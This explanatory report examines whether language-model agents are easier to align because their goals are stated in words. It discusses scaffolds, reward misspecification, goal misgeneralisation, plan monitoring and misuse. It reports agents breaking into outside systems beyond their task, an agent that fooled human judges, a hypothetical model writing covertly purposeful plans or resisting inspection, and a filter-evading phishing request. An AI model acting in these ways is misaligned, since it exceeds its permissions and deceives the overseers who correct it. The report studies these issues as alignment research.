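# Are language-model agents easier to align because their goals are stated in natural language?

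## Language-model agents and how they are given goals

A language-model agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by repeatedly calling a language model, using tools to act and notes to keep track of its work. Programmers use these agents to write and repair software, and companies use them for research, customer service and maintaining their own systems. People usually tell an agent what to achieve in ordinary sentences, much as they would tell a colleague. In an older picture of goal-directed machines, an engineer writes the goal as a mathematical function and the machine looks for ways to give that function a high value. Some researchers, including the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that stating goals in words makes agents easier to align, which roughly means getting them to do what people intend. Whether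 they are right depends on what the system does with an instruction after receiving it.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network is a large mathematical function, and training adjusts the numbers in it, called weights. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, where the context is everything the model receives at one step. This definition doesn't require the model to have desires or memory.

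In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that pure language models have no consistent long-term goals, and that they imitate a steady agent only as long as the context makes steadiness the most likely continuation. For example, a chatbot may respond to an insult with a vicious retort, but if the insult is deleted from the context, the next reply shows no grudge, because the grudge existed only in the text. Buckner has early models such as GPT-3 in mind and is more cautious about later ones, which companies have modified in several ways to make their behaviour more stable.

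Ordinary software around a model turns it into an agent. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) write in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a model becomes an agent only when something supplies it with at least memory to carry information from one call to the next and tools to act on the world. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. Some reserve "scaffold" for the parts they assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that then executes the run, but the terms overlap in practice, so this report uses "scaffold" for both.

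Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents, in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools, from workflows, in which the model follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Because the model in an agent works out how to get from the instruction to the result as it goes, what it does depends more on the instruction than it would in a workflow.

The scaffold also affects how well the same model performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of programming for mobile phones on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, so the gap is about five tasks and the sixfold ratio is somewhat uncertain, but they give several other comparisons that also show a difference between scaffolds.

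### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a small company rents cloud storage and has an agent to manage it. An administrator types, "clear out the old backups to bring the bill down". The agent in this example works like Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as Bolin (2026) describes it in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The scaffold first builds the context. It starts with standing instructions from the firm that made the agent, descriptions of the available tools (list files, read a file, delete a file, look up the bill) and a note on where the agent is running. The administrator's sentence comes after these. In Codex, each item also has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. The roles, from highest priority to lowest, are system, developer, user and assistant. The administrator's sentence has the user role.

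The scaffold then sends all this to the model, which can return either a message for the user or a request to run a tool. Here the model requests a list of the backup folder's contents with dates and sizes. So far it has produced only text and has not changed any of the company's files.

Next the scaffold decides whether to run the tool. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), which builds a small Codex-type agent from scratch, states that the software around the model makes this decision. If the scaffold refuses, the refusal goes back to the model as another observation and nothing outside has changed. Listing files is harmless, so the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The result lists 340 backups, some of them five years old and a few with names like "audit-2021-keep".

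The whole context, including the administrator's sentence, then goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats. The model's next output might be a request to delete everything older than a year, a request to open one of the audit files, or a question to the administrator about what counts as old. The loop stops when the model returns a message without a tool request, such as "I deleted 212 backups and expect the bill to fall by $400 a month".

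The goal persists because the scaffold, Codex, resends the full history with every request. The model receives the goal as text through the same channel as everything else, including the file name "audit-2021-keep". Role labels are the main thing that distinguishes the instruction from the file name.

A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit. The scaffold in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) therefore checks after each tool result whether the context has passed a threshold, and compacts it if so. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier conversation. The current version replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and opaque. So on a long job, the model may be working from a condensed version of what the administrator typed.

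Finally, a model may not follow a written instruction. If the standing instructions include "never delete audit files", the model could still try to delete one. A rule in the scaffold that rejects every deletion in the audit folder works regardless of what the model outputs. Gertler and colleagues describe written guidance as "model-visible context, not an enforced permission rule". They also distinguish permissions from sandboxing, the technical boundary around what an agent can reach. A storage agent could stay inside its sandbox and still wipe the audit archive, if the archive is in the sandbox and no permission rule forbids it.

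### Three places where a goal can sit

The oldest of the three, and the one that much of the theory of rational choice assumes, is a utility function: a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. An idealised agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility:

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here *a* is an action the agent can take and *o* is an outcome that might follow. P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the number the utility function gives the outcome. Σ is the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes, "argmax" selects the action with the largest sum, and a* is that action.

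In this form, with made-up numbers, the storage agent compares two actions. Deleting every backup older than a year has a 95% chance of saving $400 a month with no harm done, which has a utility of 400, and a 5% chance of destroying something the company needs, which has a utility of −20,000. Its expected utility is 380 − 1,000 = −620. Deleting only exact duplicates saves $150 for certain and scores 150, so the agent chooses that. But if the engineer forgot about lost data and set utility equal to dollars saved, the first action would score 400 and the second 150, and the agent would delete all the old backups. The agent calculates correctly in both cases, but it gives no weight to anything the engineer leaves out of U, which is the source of much of the worry about machines that maximise.

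A reward function is a score that engineers use in training, though people often confuse it with a goal stated in natural language. Suppose engineers let a model practise on thousands of simulated storage accounts and score each attempt by how far the bill fell. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. The scoring stops when training ends. The agent in the company's account does not look up its reward before it deletes a file, and need not have any representation of one. It acts on tendencies that the scoring left behind, and researchers have to run experiments to find out what those tendencies are.

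The third place is the stated goal, a sentence in the context that contains no numbers. "Clear out the old backups to bring the bill down" does not specify how old a backup must be, how much the bill should fall, or how many dollars a lost audit file is worth. The model has to fill in these details from what it learned in training each time it reads the sentence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves discuss the worry that agents that store goals as sentences cannot reason with probabilities and utilities. They knew of no work that added these, but they thought it could be done, since some language-model agents already give their memories numerical importance scores.

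More than one of these can apply to the same agent. A language-model agent today typically has a goal sentence in its context and weights trained with a series of reward functions, and nobody has written it a utility function. An observer can still ask which aim best predicts what the agent does across varied situations (its operative objective). That aim might be the one stated in the sentence, one instilled by the rewards, or neither.

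### How current models come to follow instructions

The reward functions enter late in a longer process, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) outlines. It starts with pre-training, in which developers expose a network to billions or trillions of examples, a large share of them human-written text, and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about backups, bills and auditors, but it has no particular disposition to follow instructions. Given the administrator's sentence, it might well continue it with the next line of an office email.

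Instruction training makes the administrator's sentence work as a request. Developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

The next stage is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which Bengio and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers set tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, and reward the model when its result passes the check. They also train models to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This stage comes closest to the older picture of AI as a machine that acts to raise a score. It has become more important, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in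 capability have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training.

It is less certain how well any of this prepares a model to work as an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that many current alignment methods rest on comparisons between two text outputs for a single short input, which is very different from forty rounds of listing, reading and deleting files. Gertler and colleagues, however, note that developers also train models together with particular scaffolds. Both can be true if the training that shapes conduct consists mostly of short exchanges and the practice with tools mainly raises success rates. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the leading companies publish little about how they train their most advanced models.

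### What "aligned" means, and three questions to keep apart

Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity of an AI model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. For an agent with a stated goal, the natural starting point is its principals, the people and organisations whose instructions it is supposed to follow. The storage agent has at least two principals, the firm that made it and the company that uses it, and they may want different things.

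Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a narrower standard. Because they are concerned with catastrophe, they call a system fully aligned if it has an acceptably low probability of seeking power. A storage agent that wipes the audit archive and then waits for its next task would meet this standard, but most people would not call it aligned. A wider definition is more useful for judging whether instructions in words work. Under that definition, an agent is aligned to the extent that it does what its principals intend, within limits they would take for granted, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones.

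On this definition, alignment is a property of the whole agent, including its scaffold. OpenAI developed an evaluation after its models broke into outside systems during security tests in July 2026. Gertler and colleagues relay OpenAI's preliminary finding that the models' measured propensity to compromise systems outside the scope of their task could be more than 100 times lower under a released product's scaffold and standing instructions than in the research set-up. The figure is the developer's own and comes from a single evaluation, and Gertler and colleagues warn against treating it as a general safety multiplier. Still, it would be odd to call the model aligned or misaligned without saying which set-up it was in.

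Now suppose the audit archive is gone. At least three different things could have gone wrong, and they call for different repairs.

The agent may not have understood the instruction. Perhaps it took "old backups" to mean every file with an early date, when anyone in the office would have known that the audit files were exempt. Here, an agent understands an instruction if it can work out what the administrator meant and would say so if asked, whether or not it has any inner experience of comprehension.

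The agent may also have understood the instruction but not followed it. It could have listed the audit files as exempt in its own notes and then deleted them twenty steps later because the notes were no longer in its context, because a text file in the folder contained a contrary instruction, or because training had rewarded lower bills so heavily that the tendency to cut them outweighed the instruction. Testing only whether the agent can explain the instruction would not detect any of these failures.

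The remaining possibility is that the agent did exactly what the administrator meant, and the administrator was wrong. Perhaps the law required the company to keep those files for seven years and nobody in the office knew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies two terms from systems engineering to AI that help describe this case. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"). Validation means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society ("did I build the right system?"). An agent that deletes the files as instructed passes verification but fails validation. Understanding the instruction better or following it more strictly would not have prevented the mistake, but asking the company's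 lawyer might have.

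## The argument that goals in words are easier to align

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made their case in 2023, when language-model agents were new and not very capable. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on GPT-3.5. Park and colleagues built the town and gave each resident a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals. The program records what each resident observes in a written memory, and the language model uses the important parts to plan the resident's next day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people to vote for him, and by evening the whole town is talking about his chances.

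Anyone can explain Sam's day as they would a person's: he talks to voters because he wants to win and believes that talking to them will help. The sentences that play the part of this desire and belief are in a file that people can read. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have some sympathy for the idea that such agents really have beliefs and desires, but their argument only requires the agents to behave as though they do.

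The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an agent that can form and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. The harder AGI is to align, the more likely people are to lose control of it. Reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and the difficulty of seeing why a neural network does what it does all make it hard to align. Language agents, whose goals are stated in words, reduce or eliminate all three problems. And if anyone can build AGI, they can build it as a language agent, by giving the existing design better tools, more memory and a model that reasons better. So the rise of language agents should lower our estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Most of the disagreement is about whether stating goals in words deals with the three problems.

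### Specifying the task

Reward misspecification means that the training score fails to capture what its designers wanted. In 2017, Popov and colleagues wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, since a stacked brick sits higher. The agent learned to flip the red brick over, which raised its bottom face without stacking anything.

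A similar failure occurred in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent rewarded only for winning has trouble working out which of its moves helped, so engineers often add smaller rewards for steps along the way. In this game, the agent scored points for hitting targets on the course. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race.

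Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that with a language agent, you don't need a formula for a stacked brick. You can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", because the model has learned that flipping a brick over is not a way to do that. You can write "Try to win the race" without mentioning targets. Likewise, nobody has to remember to penalize the storage agent for losing data, because an administrator who types "bring the bill down" can rely on the model having learned that companies don't want to lose their records.

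For tasks like these the argument is convincing. But it only covers how a principal states the task, and a model's behavior also depends on its training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini warn that training on human approval is prone to misspecification. One agent trained to grasp a ball learned instead to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. Language models trained on approval tend to adjust their answers to fit the user's likely views. If the storage agent's model was trained on the wrong rewards, it will have the resulting flaws however well the administrator words her request.

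### Means, ends and coincidences

Even with the right reward, a system can do well in training by pursuing something that only correlates with the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, so picking up another key always made sense. When they moved it to a setting with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys for their own sake. Training reinforces the steps that reliably lead to reward, so an agent can come to treat those steps as goals in themselves. This matters more for very capable systems, because power helps with almost any goal, and an agent that can't tell such steps from its goals might come to seek power for its own sake.

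Coincidences in the training environment cause the same problem. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape, so its choice depended on its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer one pattern over another that fits the data equally well. More varied training does not always help. Agents trained to find cheese in a maze learned to head for the upper right corner, and they still did so when the researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training.

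Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that stating the goal in words solves both versions of the problem. An agent that knows its goal is to open chests, and that keys are useful for this, will collect as many keys as there are chests. You can also tell the agent whether colour or shape matters.

But you can only tell the model about a coincidence that you have noticed. In the storage company, "old" and "no longer needed" usually go together, and the administrator may never have considered which she means. The audit files are old but still needed, so the model has to choose between the two meanings, as the maze agent had to choose between the red line and the yellow gem. The model will probably choose better, because it has learned what audits are. But its choice still depends on its training, which can also lead to misgeneralisation. One of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own examples is InstructGPT,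 an early instruction-following model that OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. It also explained how to steal without getting caught, as if it had learned to be helpful whether or not the question was harmless.

They also consider a very unfamiliar situation, in which a language agent runs a mining submersible on the seabed, out of contact with its overseers, and discovers an unknown form of intelligent life that the mining is harming. They accept that there is a real danger the agent would keep mining, which would be a kind of goal misgeneralisation. They reply that a human might do the same, and that engineers could at least give the agent an automatic safety monitor. The comparison with people seems fair, but accepting this danger is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that goals in words "effectively" eliminate worries about misgeneralisation.

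### Reading the plan

The remaining problem is that people often can't tell why a neural network acts as it does. In one game of the board game Go, commentators thought the program AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal. A system that wins in ways experts can't follow is hard to predict, and a hostile one might defeat people with strategies they have never seen.

An overseer can open a language agent's memory and read its goal and plan. The network that writes the plan is still opaque, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that their proposal may do little for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings. They compare this with how we understand a colleague by asking for her reasons, even though we can't read her neurons. Readable plans are also easy to check. A second model could grade each plan for danger and stop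 the agent if the plan is too dangerous, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

How reliable these checks are depends on how closely the written reasons match what produces the action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that if you asked GPT-4 for the pros and cons of a plan, its answers would reliably match the ways it would change the plan in other circumstances. Experiments could test this claim, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give none.

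### The probabilities

To estimate how much difference this makes, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a calculation from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI systems that seek power. Carlsmith breaks the path to an existential catastrophe, a disaster from which humanity never recovers, into six steps, each stated as a claim. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assume that AGI arrives and use the last four claims. Each probability in the table assumes that the claims above it are true.

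| Claim | Carlsmith | Larger cuts | Smaller cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that is unlikely to seek power is much harder to build than equally capable AGI that isn't safe in this way | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity loses power for good | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
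| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The probabilities in Carlsmith's column multiply to 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.0988, or about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents "very substantially" reduce the probability that safe AGI is much harder to build, because principals can state goals and limits (such as "Do not harm humans") in words. They think language agents also "very substantially" reduce the probability that power-seeking grows beyond human control, because people can catch an agent whose plans they can read. They think the probability of dangerous inputs falls only "moderately". The last two columns show the results under two interpretations of these adverbs. In the column with larger cuts, "very substantially" means dividing by ten and "moderately" means halving. In the column with smaller cuts, they mean reductions of 50% and 25%.

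If "very substantially" divides a probability by *v* and "moderately" divides it by *m*, the total risk falls by a factor of *v*²*m*. The larger cuts give 10² × 2 = 200, and the smaller ones give 2² × 4/3, or a little over 5. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim that the risk should fall about tenfold overall, which neither example produces. Cuts of, say, 60%, 40% and 60% would, since 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096. Tenfold lies between their two examples, which they offer only as illustrations, so this isn't a contradiction. But the arithmetic barely constrains the answer, because two readings of the same adverbs give results that differ by a factor of nearly 40.

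Carlsmith's numbers are his own estimates, and the revisions are estimates of how far to move them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that they find it difficult to assign precise probabilities here, and that they mean their revisions to cover both how safe language agents are and how likely people are to deploy them.

The multiplication is also less reliable than it looks. The estimated probability that power-seeking will get out of hand applies only if safe AGI turned out to be hard to build and some systems have already sought power. In that case, something has gone wrong with the argument for language agents, and whatever went wrong may have made their written plans less trustworthy too, so it's odd to still apply the full tenfold cut for readable plans.

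Doubt about the argument as a whole matters even more. If you think it equally likely that the larger cuts are right and that language agents make no difference, your estimate should be the average of 0.05% and 10%, or about 5%, which is a twofold reduction rather than a 200-fold one. To get a tenfold reduction this way, you would have to be about 90% confident in the larger cuts.

### Herd's version

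Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks, reached a similar view in 2023. He expected developers to add memory, planning and self-monitoring to language models and to give the resulting agents their main goals in ordinary language. He called aligning an agent through these goals "natural language alignment", and traced the approach to a 2021 book by David Shapiro. Such an agent could weigh ethical goals against practical ones in English, so people could follow its reasoning.

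His main addition to the argument concerns the alignment tax, the extra expense or lost performance that comes from making a system safe. Many alignment proposals would have developers train their systems in ways they would not otherwise choose, and it isn't clear who would persuade them to. But companies already want agents that take instructions in words, and much of the work that keeps an agent on a practical task also keeps it on an ethical one. This seems right, but the commercial incentive only covers failures that customers notice. A storage company will quickly drop an agent that forgets what it was doing, but it may be very happy with one that saves money by deleting files nobody will look for until the next audit.

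In 2024 he placed natural language alignment in a wider family of approaches that he called "goals selected from learned knowledge". He explains the idea by imagining trying to teach an alien what kindness is. You could show it many examples of people helping each other and helping animals. It might learn what you meant, or it might learn a similar concept, such as charity with a hint of condescension. If you could read its mind, you could wait until it thought of something like kindness and signal "that!". If it knew some of your language, you could say "kindness" and add a few words to explain what you meant.

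Training goals into an agent with rewards is like using only the examples. The alternative is to let the system learn about the world first and then pick its goal from the concepts it already has, either by finding them inside the network or by naming them. He expects those concepts to be better than any that rewards would produce. A system that learns by prediction compares its guess with everything that happened, but a reward gives it only a single number for how well things went. Words also tend to carry over to new situations, because the words around them help fix their meaning.

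In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix makes a claim that is stronger in one respect, that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. If that is true, trying to align a powerful system without language would be a mistake, but it wouldn't follow that a system with language is aligned, or even easy to align.

Herd acknowledged many limits to his proposal from the beginning. A capable agent would write far more than anyone could read, and the text might not match the processing behind it. The model's idea of human flourishing might differ from ours in ways that only show up in strange circumstances, and its concepts could shift if any part of the network kept learning. He therefore prefers modest goals. He would not trust a current model to grasp "human flourishing" in every context, but he thinks it can grasp an instruction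 to make sure that a particular team can shut it down for adjustments. Even this is tricky, he notes, because an agent that aims to keep its goals stable might resist inspection in case its inspectors change them.

He expected selecting goals in words to avoid the problems of rewards because it involves no reinforcement learning. But he conceded that developers could use both at once, which would bring those problems back. That concession matters more today than it did then, because developers now put models through outcome-based reinforcement learning before anyone gives them a goal in words.

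By September 2026 Herd was much more guarded. He thinks people can probably align language-model agents until they are about as competent and autonomous as a human, "but then it gets really dicey". He puts humanity's chances of long-term survival at around 50%. He would shut down AGI development if he could, but he doubts the whole world would agree to stop. He increasingly suspects that researchers should build human-like language agents because the alternatives look harder to align, but he says he hasn't had enough careful criticism to know whether this is wishful thinking.

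Herd is cautious partly because an agent may think about its own goals. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) describes a hypothetical future version of Anthropic's Claude that is very helpful and reasons a great deal during long tasks. It has enough memory for its conclusions about its goals to have lasting effects, and Herd argues that those conclusions are very hard to predict. In the 2023 argument, reasoning in language helps an agent work out what its instruction means, but here it also lets the agent reconsider whether the instruction is really its goal.

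### What the case takes for granted

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider whether the model inside an agent might have goals of its own. They imagine an advanced model, GPT-10, that is supposed to plan a Valentine's Day party and writes a plan that secretly serves some other purpose. They think this is unlikely, for two reasons. First, the model isn't told that its outputs drive an agent and has no information about how the rest of the agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and no way to tell which answers would steer the agent. Second, running the agent does not change the model's weights, so the model could pursue a long-term plan only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

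The first assumption fits Smallville better than Codex, whose scaffold sends the model a list of tools and a note on where it is running. If that list includes "delete a file", the model has a fairly strong hint that its output can cause real actions.

The second is still a good description of many agents, but developers have a strong motive to change that. A reader commenting on Herd's 2025 post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* argues that models with frozen weights can learn almost nothing new after release, and that this is probably the only obstacle to AI systems that could take over a remote worker's whole job. An agent that updated its weights would learn things that never appear in its notes.

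Fixed weights also give less protection than Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest. Suppose training has slightly biased the storage agent's model toward lower bills. Every call runs the same weights, so the bias recurs even if the model leaves no secret notes for later calls. Over a hundred decisions, it can empty an archive without any plan to do so.

Their case also depends on language agents staying competitive with other designs. They expected these agents to struggle with tasks that require practical know-how or experimentation, and worried that investment would move to reinforcement learning as a result. They suggested adding separate modules trained by reinforcement learning for narrow tasks, and improving an agent's memory and tools while keeping a model of about GPT-4's ability, which they considered less likely to be dangerous. Developers have instead made the models much more capable,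 partly with reinforcement learning. This makes it hard to apply the paper's recommendation to invest in language agents rather than reinforcement-learning agents, because the same system can be both.

The argument also makes an assumption about where a model's competence comes from. According to *Foom & Doom 2*, when a language model produces a skilful output today, it is nearly always because a human would have produced it in similar circumstances. If that's right, it helps to explain why the model interprets "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" sensibly, as people do. The essay predicts that this will be less true of future systems, whose skilful outputs would come from explicit plans to bring about what the system wants. Such a system might understand the sentence just as well without being disposed to follow it, and much of the argument for goals in words depends on systems that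 understand instructions also being disposed to follow them.

### Misuse

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini set aside catastrophes that people cause on purpose. Yum (2024), in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, grants that language agents are easier to align but argues that this is a reason to worry. If goals in words make it easier to align AI with human intentions, that includes intentions that lead to harm. Yum expects more people to build harmful systems as a result, and concludes that language agents will probably do more harm than good.

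Some of the benefit will almost certainly go to the wrong people. Someone who could never have written a reward function can give an agent a destructive goal by typing a sentence, whether out of malice, carelessness or misinformation. Yum points out that readable plans can also help people with harmful aims. A group that wants to use AI to make a biological weapon might hold back for fear of an accident, but feel safer going ahead if it could read the agent's reasoning.

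Yum offers three reasons, which he calls speculative, for thinking that the harm will outweigh the good. Some harms are irreversible, while no benefit guarantees permanent safety. Criminals, unlike honest developers, don't have to wait for tests and regulators. Causing damage is also generally easier than keeping something beneficial working.

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that reducing one risk may increase the other, but argues that Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum lists good and bad things that aligned AI might bring in a table, including better cancer detection, surveillance and biological weapons, and weighs the good against the bad. But better cancer detection and wider surveillance are coming whether or not anyone solves alignment, so most of the table has little bearing on the question. Yum should instead compare the difference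 that easier alignment makes to each outcome. The table also omits catastrophe from misaligned AI, which language agents are supposed to prevent.

Yum argues that misaligned systems are often fairly harmless, and gives examples such as a program meant to write Christmas carols that produced nonsense. Kirk-Giannini replies that these are simple systems failing at their jobs, and that the worry is about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended.

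Kirk-Giannini has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his reply doesn't show that easier alignment does more good than harm. The smaller cuts in the table of probabilities lower the risk of a misalignment catastrophe from about 10% to 1.9%. If a catastrophe from misuse would be equally bad, easier alignment would have to raise its probability by more than 8 percentage points, which is a lot, to make things worse overall. But if language agents lower the misalignment risk by only one point, raising the misuse risk by just over one point would be enough. So the answer to Yum depends on the same uncertain estimates as the original argument.

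The trade-off would be less severe if agents could be obedient within limits. The storage agent could delete its own company's backups on request but refuse to break into a competitor's. Yum doubts that such limits will hold, because users keep finding ways around them. He cites a journalist who at first failed to get a phishing email from ChatGPT, but then easily got it to write a convincing technical-support note urging her editor to download and install a system update. *The AI Alignment Paradox* raises the related concern that aligning a model better with one set of values may make it easier for someone else to realign it with the opposite values.

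Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard misalignment and misuse as severe dangers and agree that reducing one can increase the other, but argue that some approaches to alignment can in principle avoid this trade-off. Building an agent that simply follows instructions doesn't seem to be one of those approaches. Herd expects developers to keep aiming for such agents, but lists as one drawback that they would allow selfish people to seize control.

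## How a model interprets an instruction, and whether understanding is enough

The argument that goals stated in natural language make agents easier to align depends on the model filling in what the words leave out. If an administrator types "clear out the old backups to bring the bill down", for example, the model has to work out which backups count as old. But the agent must also act on that understanding, and researchers were debating whether a machine would do so long before any machine could understand the instruction.

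### Recovering intent from words

Most instructions have more than one possible meaning, and a listener chooses between them using two kinds of knowledge. One is what the speaker is likely to want in her situation. The other is how likely she would be to put it in these words if she did want it. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(reading | words, context) ∝ P(words | reading, context) × P(reading | context)

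A reading is one possible meaning of the instruction, the context is everything else the listener knows, and the vertical bar means "given". The last term, the prior, is the probability of the reading before the listener considers the exact words. The term before it, the likelihood, is the probability that someone who meant this would have chosen these words. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". You multiply the two terms for each reading, then divide each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

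Suppose the storage agent has two readings to choose from. In reading A, the administrator wants it to delete the backups that have passed the expiry date in the company's retention schedule. In reading B, she wants it to delete everything except the newest backup. Most companies with a retention schedule want to follow it, so A has the higher prior. The words also favour A slightly, because someone who wanted B would often say something like "just keep the latest one". With invented numbers:

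| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the expired backups | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| B: delete all but the newest | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The products add up to 0.54, and 0.42 / 0.54 is about 0.78. (The two likelihoods add up to 1 only by coincidence, since they answer different questions.)

The words raise the probability of A only from 0.70 to 0.78, so most of the listener's confidence comes from what it already knew. If the company had never set any expiry dates, the prior for A might be 0.2. The products would then be 0.12 for A and 0.32 for B, and the probability of A would fall to about 0.27, so the same sentence from the same person would more likely mean B. An agent therefore has to look for a retention schedule before it can interpret the instruction well, and an agent that starts deleting as soon as it has a list of files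 is partly guessing.

The formula also divides probability only among the readings the listener has thought of. Under either A or B, the agent would delete "audit-2021-keep" if its expiry date has passed. A listener who knows what an audit is will consider a third reading, which is to delete the expired backups except any that someone has marked to keep, and will probably prefer it. Much of the skill is in thinking of that reading. Whether the agent should then act or ask first also depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

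All this describes the task, not the network's internals. A model need not store a number for reading A or multiply anything by 0.7, but training pushes it towards the same result. Working out what the sender of an office email wanted helps a model predict the reply, because the reply usually deals with that. When people later judge the model's answers, they judge them by what they meant to ask for.

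A machine that took instructions literally would ignore the prior about what the user likely meant and accept any outcome that satisfied the words. If asked to delete old backups, it could delete yesterday's because it is older than today's.

### How well current models infer intent

Everyday experience suggests that language models mostly no longer interpret instructions this literally. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, wrote that GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he had literally asked for, and usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expected models in the near future to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do. He offered to bet on this, and still held the same view a year later.

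These are one user's judgements about a model that is now old. Barnett didn't score GPT-4 on a set of instructions or compare it with people, and even a high score could be misleading. A storage agent that always chose reading A would be right at every company with a retention schedule, even if it never checked for one. A better test would give an agent the same instruction at companies with and without a schedule, and check whether it deleted different files. It would also include cases where the correct reading makes the task harder, because when the correct reading is also the easier one, an agent trying to finish quickly will behave the same as one trying to do what the administrator meant.

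Evidence that a model interprets instructions well would also have to cover the kind of work the agent will do. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an AI system can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people, so we should expect even the most capable systems to sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. If so, one absurd misreading wouldn't show that a model is generally bad at interpreting instructions, and a good record of answering questions in a chat window wouldn't show that it can tell which files a company needs.

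More recent evidence comes from *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist discusses the incident where the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He reports that the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people into helping them, but took other actions outside the scope of their task and against the spirit of values they had been taught in other settings. A person who understood why she shouldn't trick an employee into handing over a password would normally see that she shouldn't break in some other way.

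It isn't clear from this account whether the agents didn't realize the other actions were off limits, or realized it and took them anyway.

Pachocki distinguishes two things a developer might want, goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been set, which includes trying to understand what people want. Value alignment is whether it can hold general principles and act reasonably when its objectives are unclear or conflicting, or the situation is unfamiliar. He admits the boundary is blurry, because anyone who really cares about a goal has to work out the intentions and values behind it. The storage agent can't pursue the administrator's goal properly without knowing that companies value their records, even though she never mentioned records.

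### Whether a genie that knows will care

The older dispute began with machines that took no instructions in English. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines that your elderly mother is in a burning building and you can't go in after her, but you own a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome you specified occurs. You show it a photograph of your mother and use a set of scanners to tell it to maximise her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, which moves her away from the centre by throwing her body into the air.

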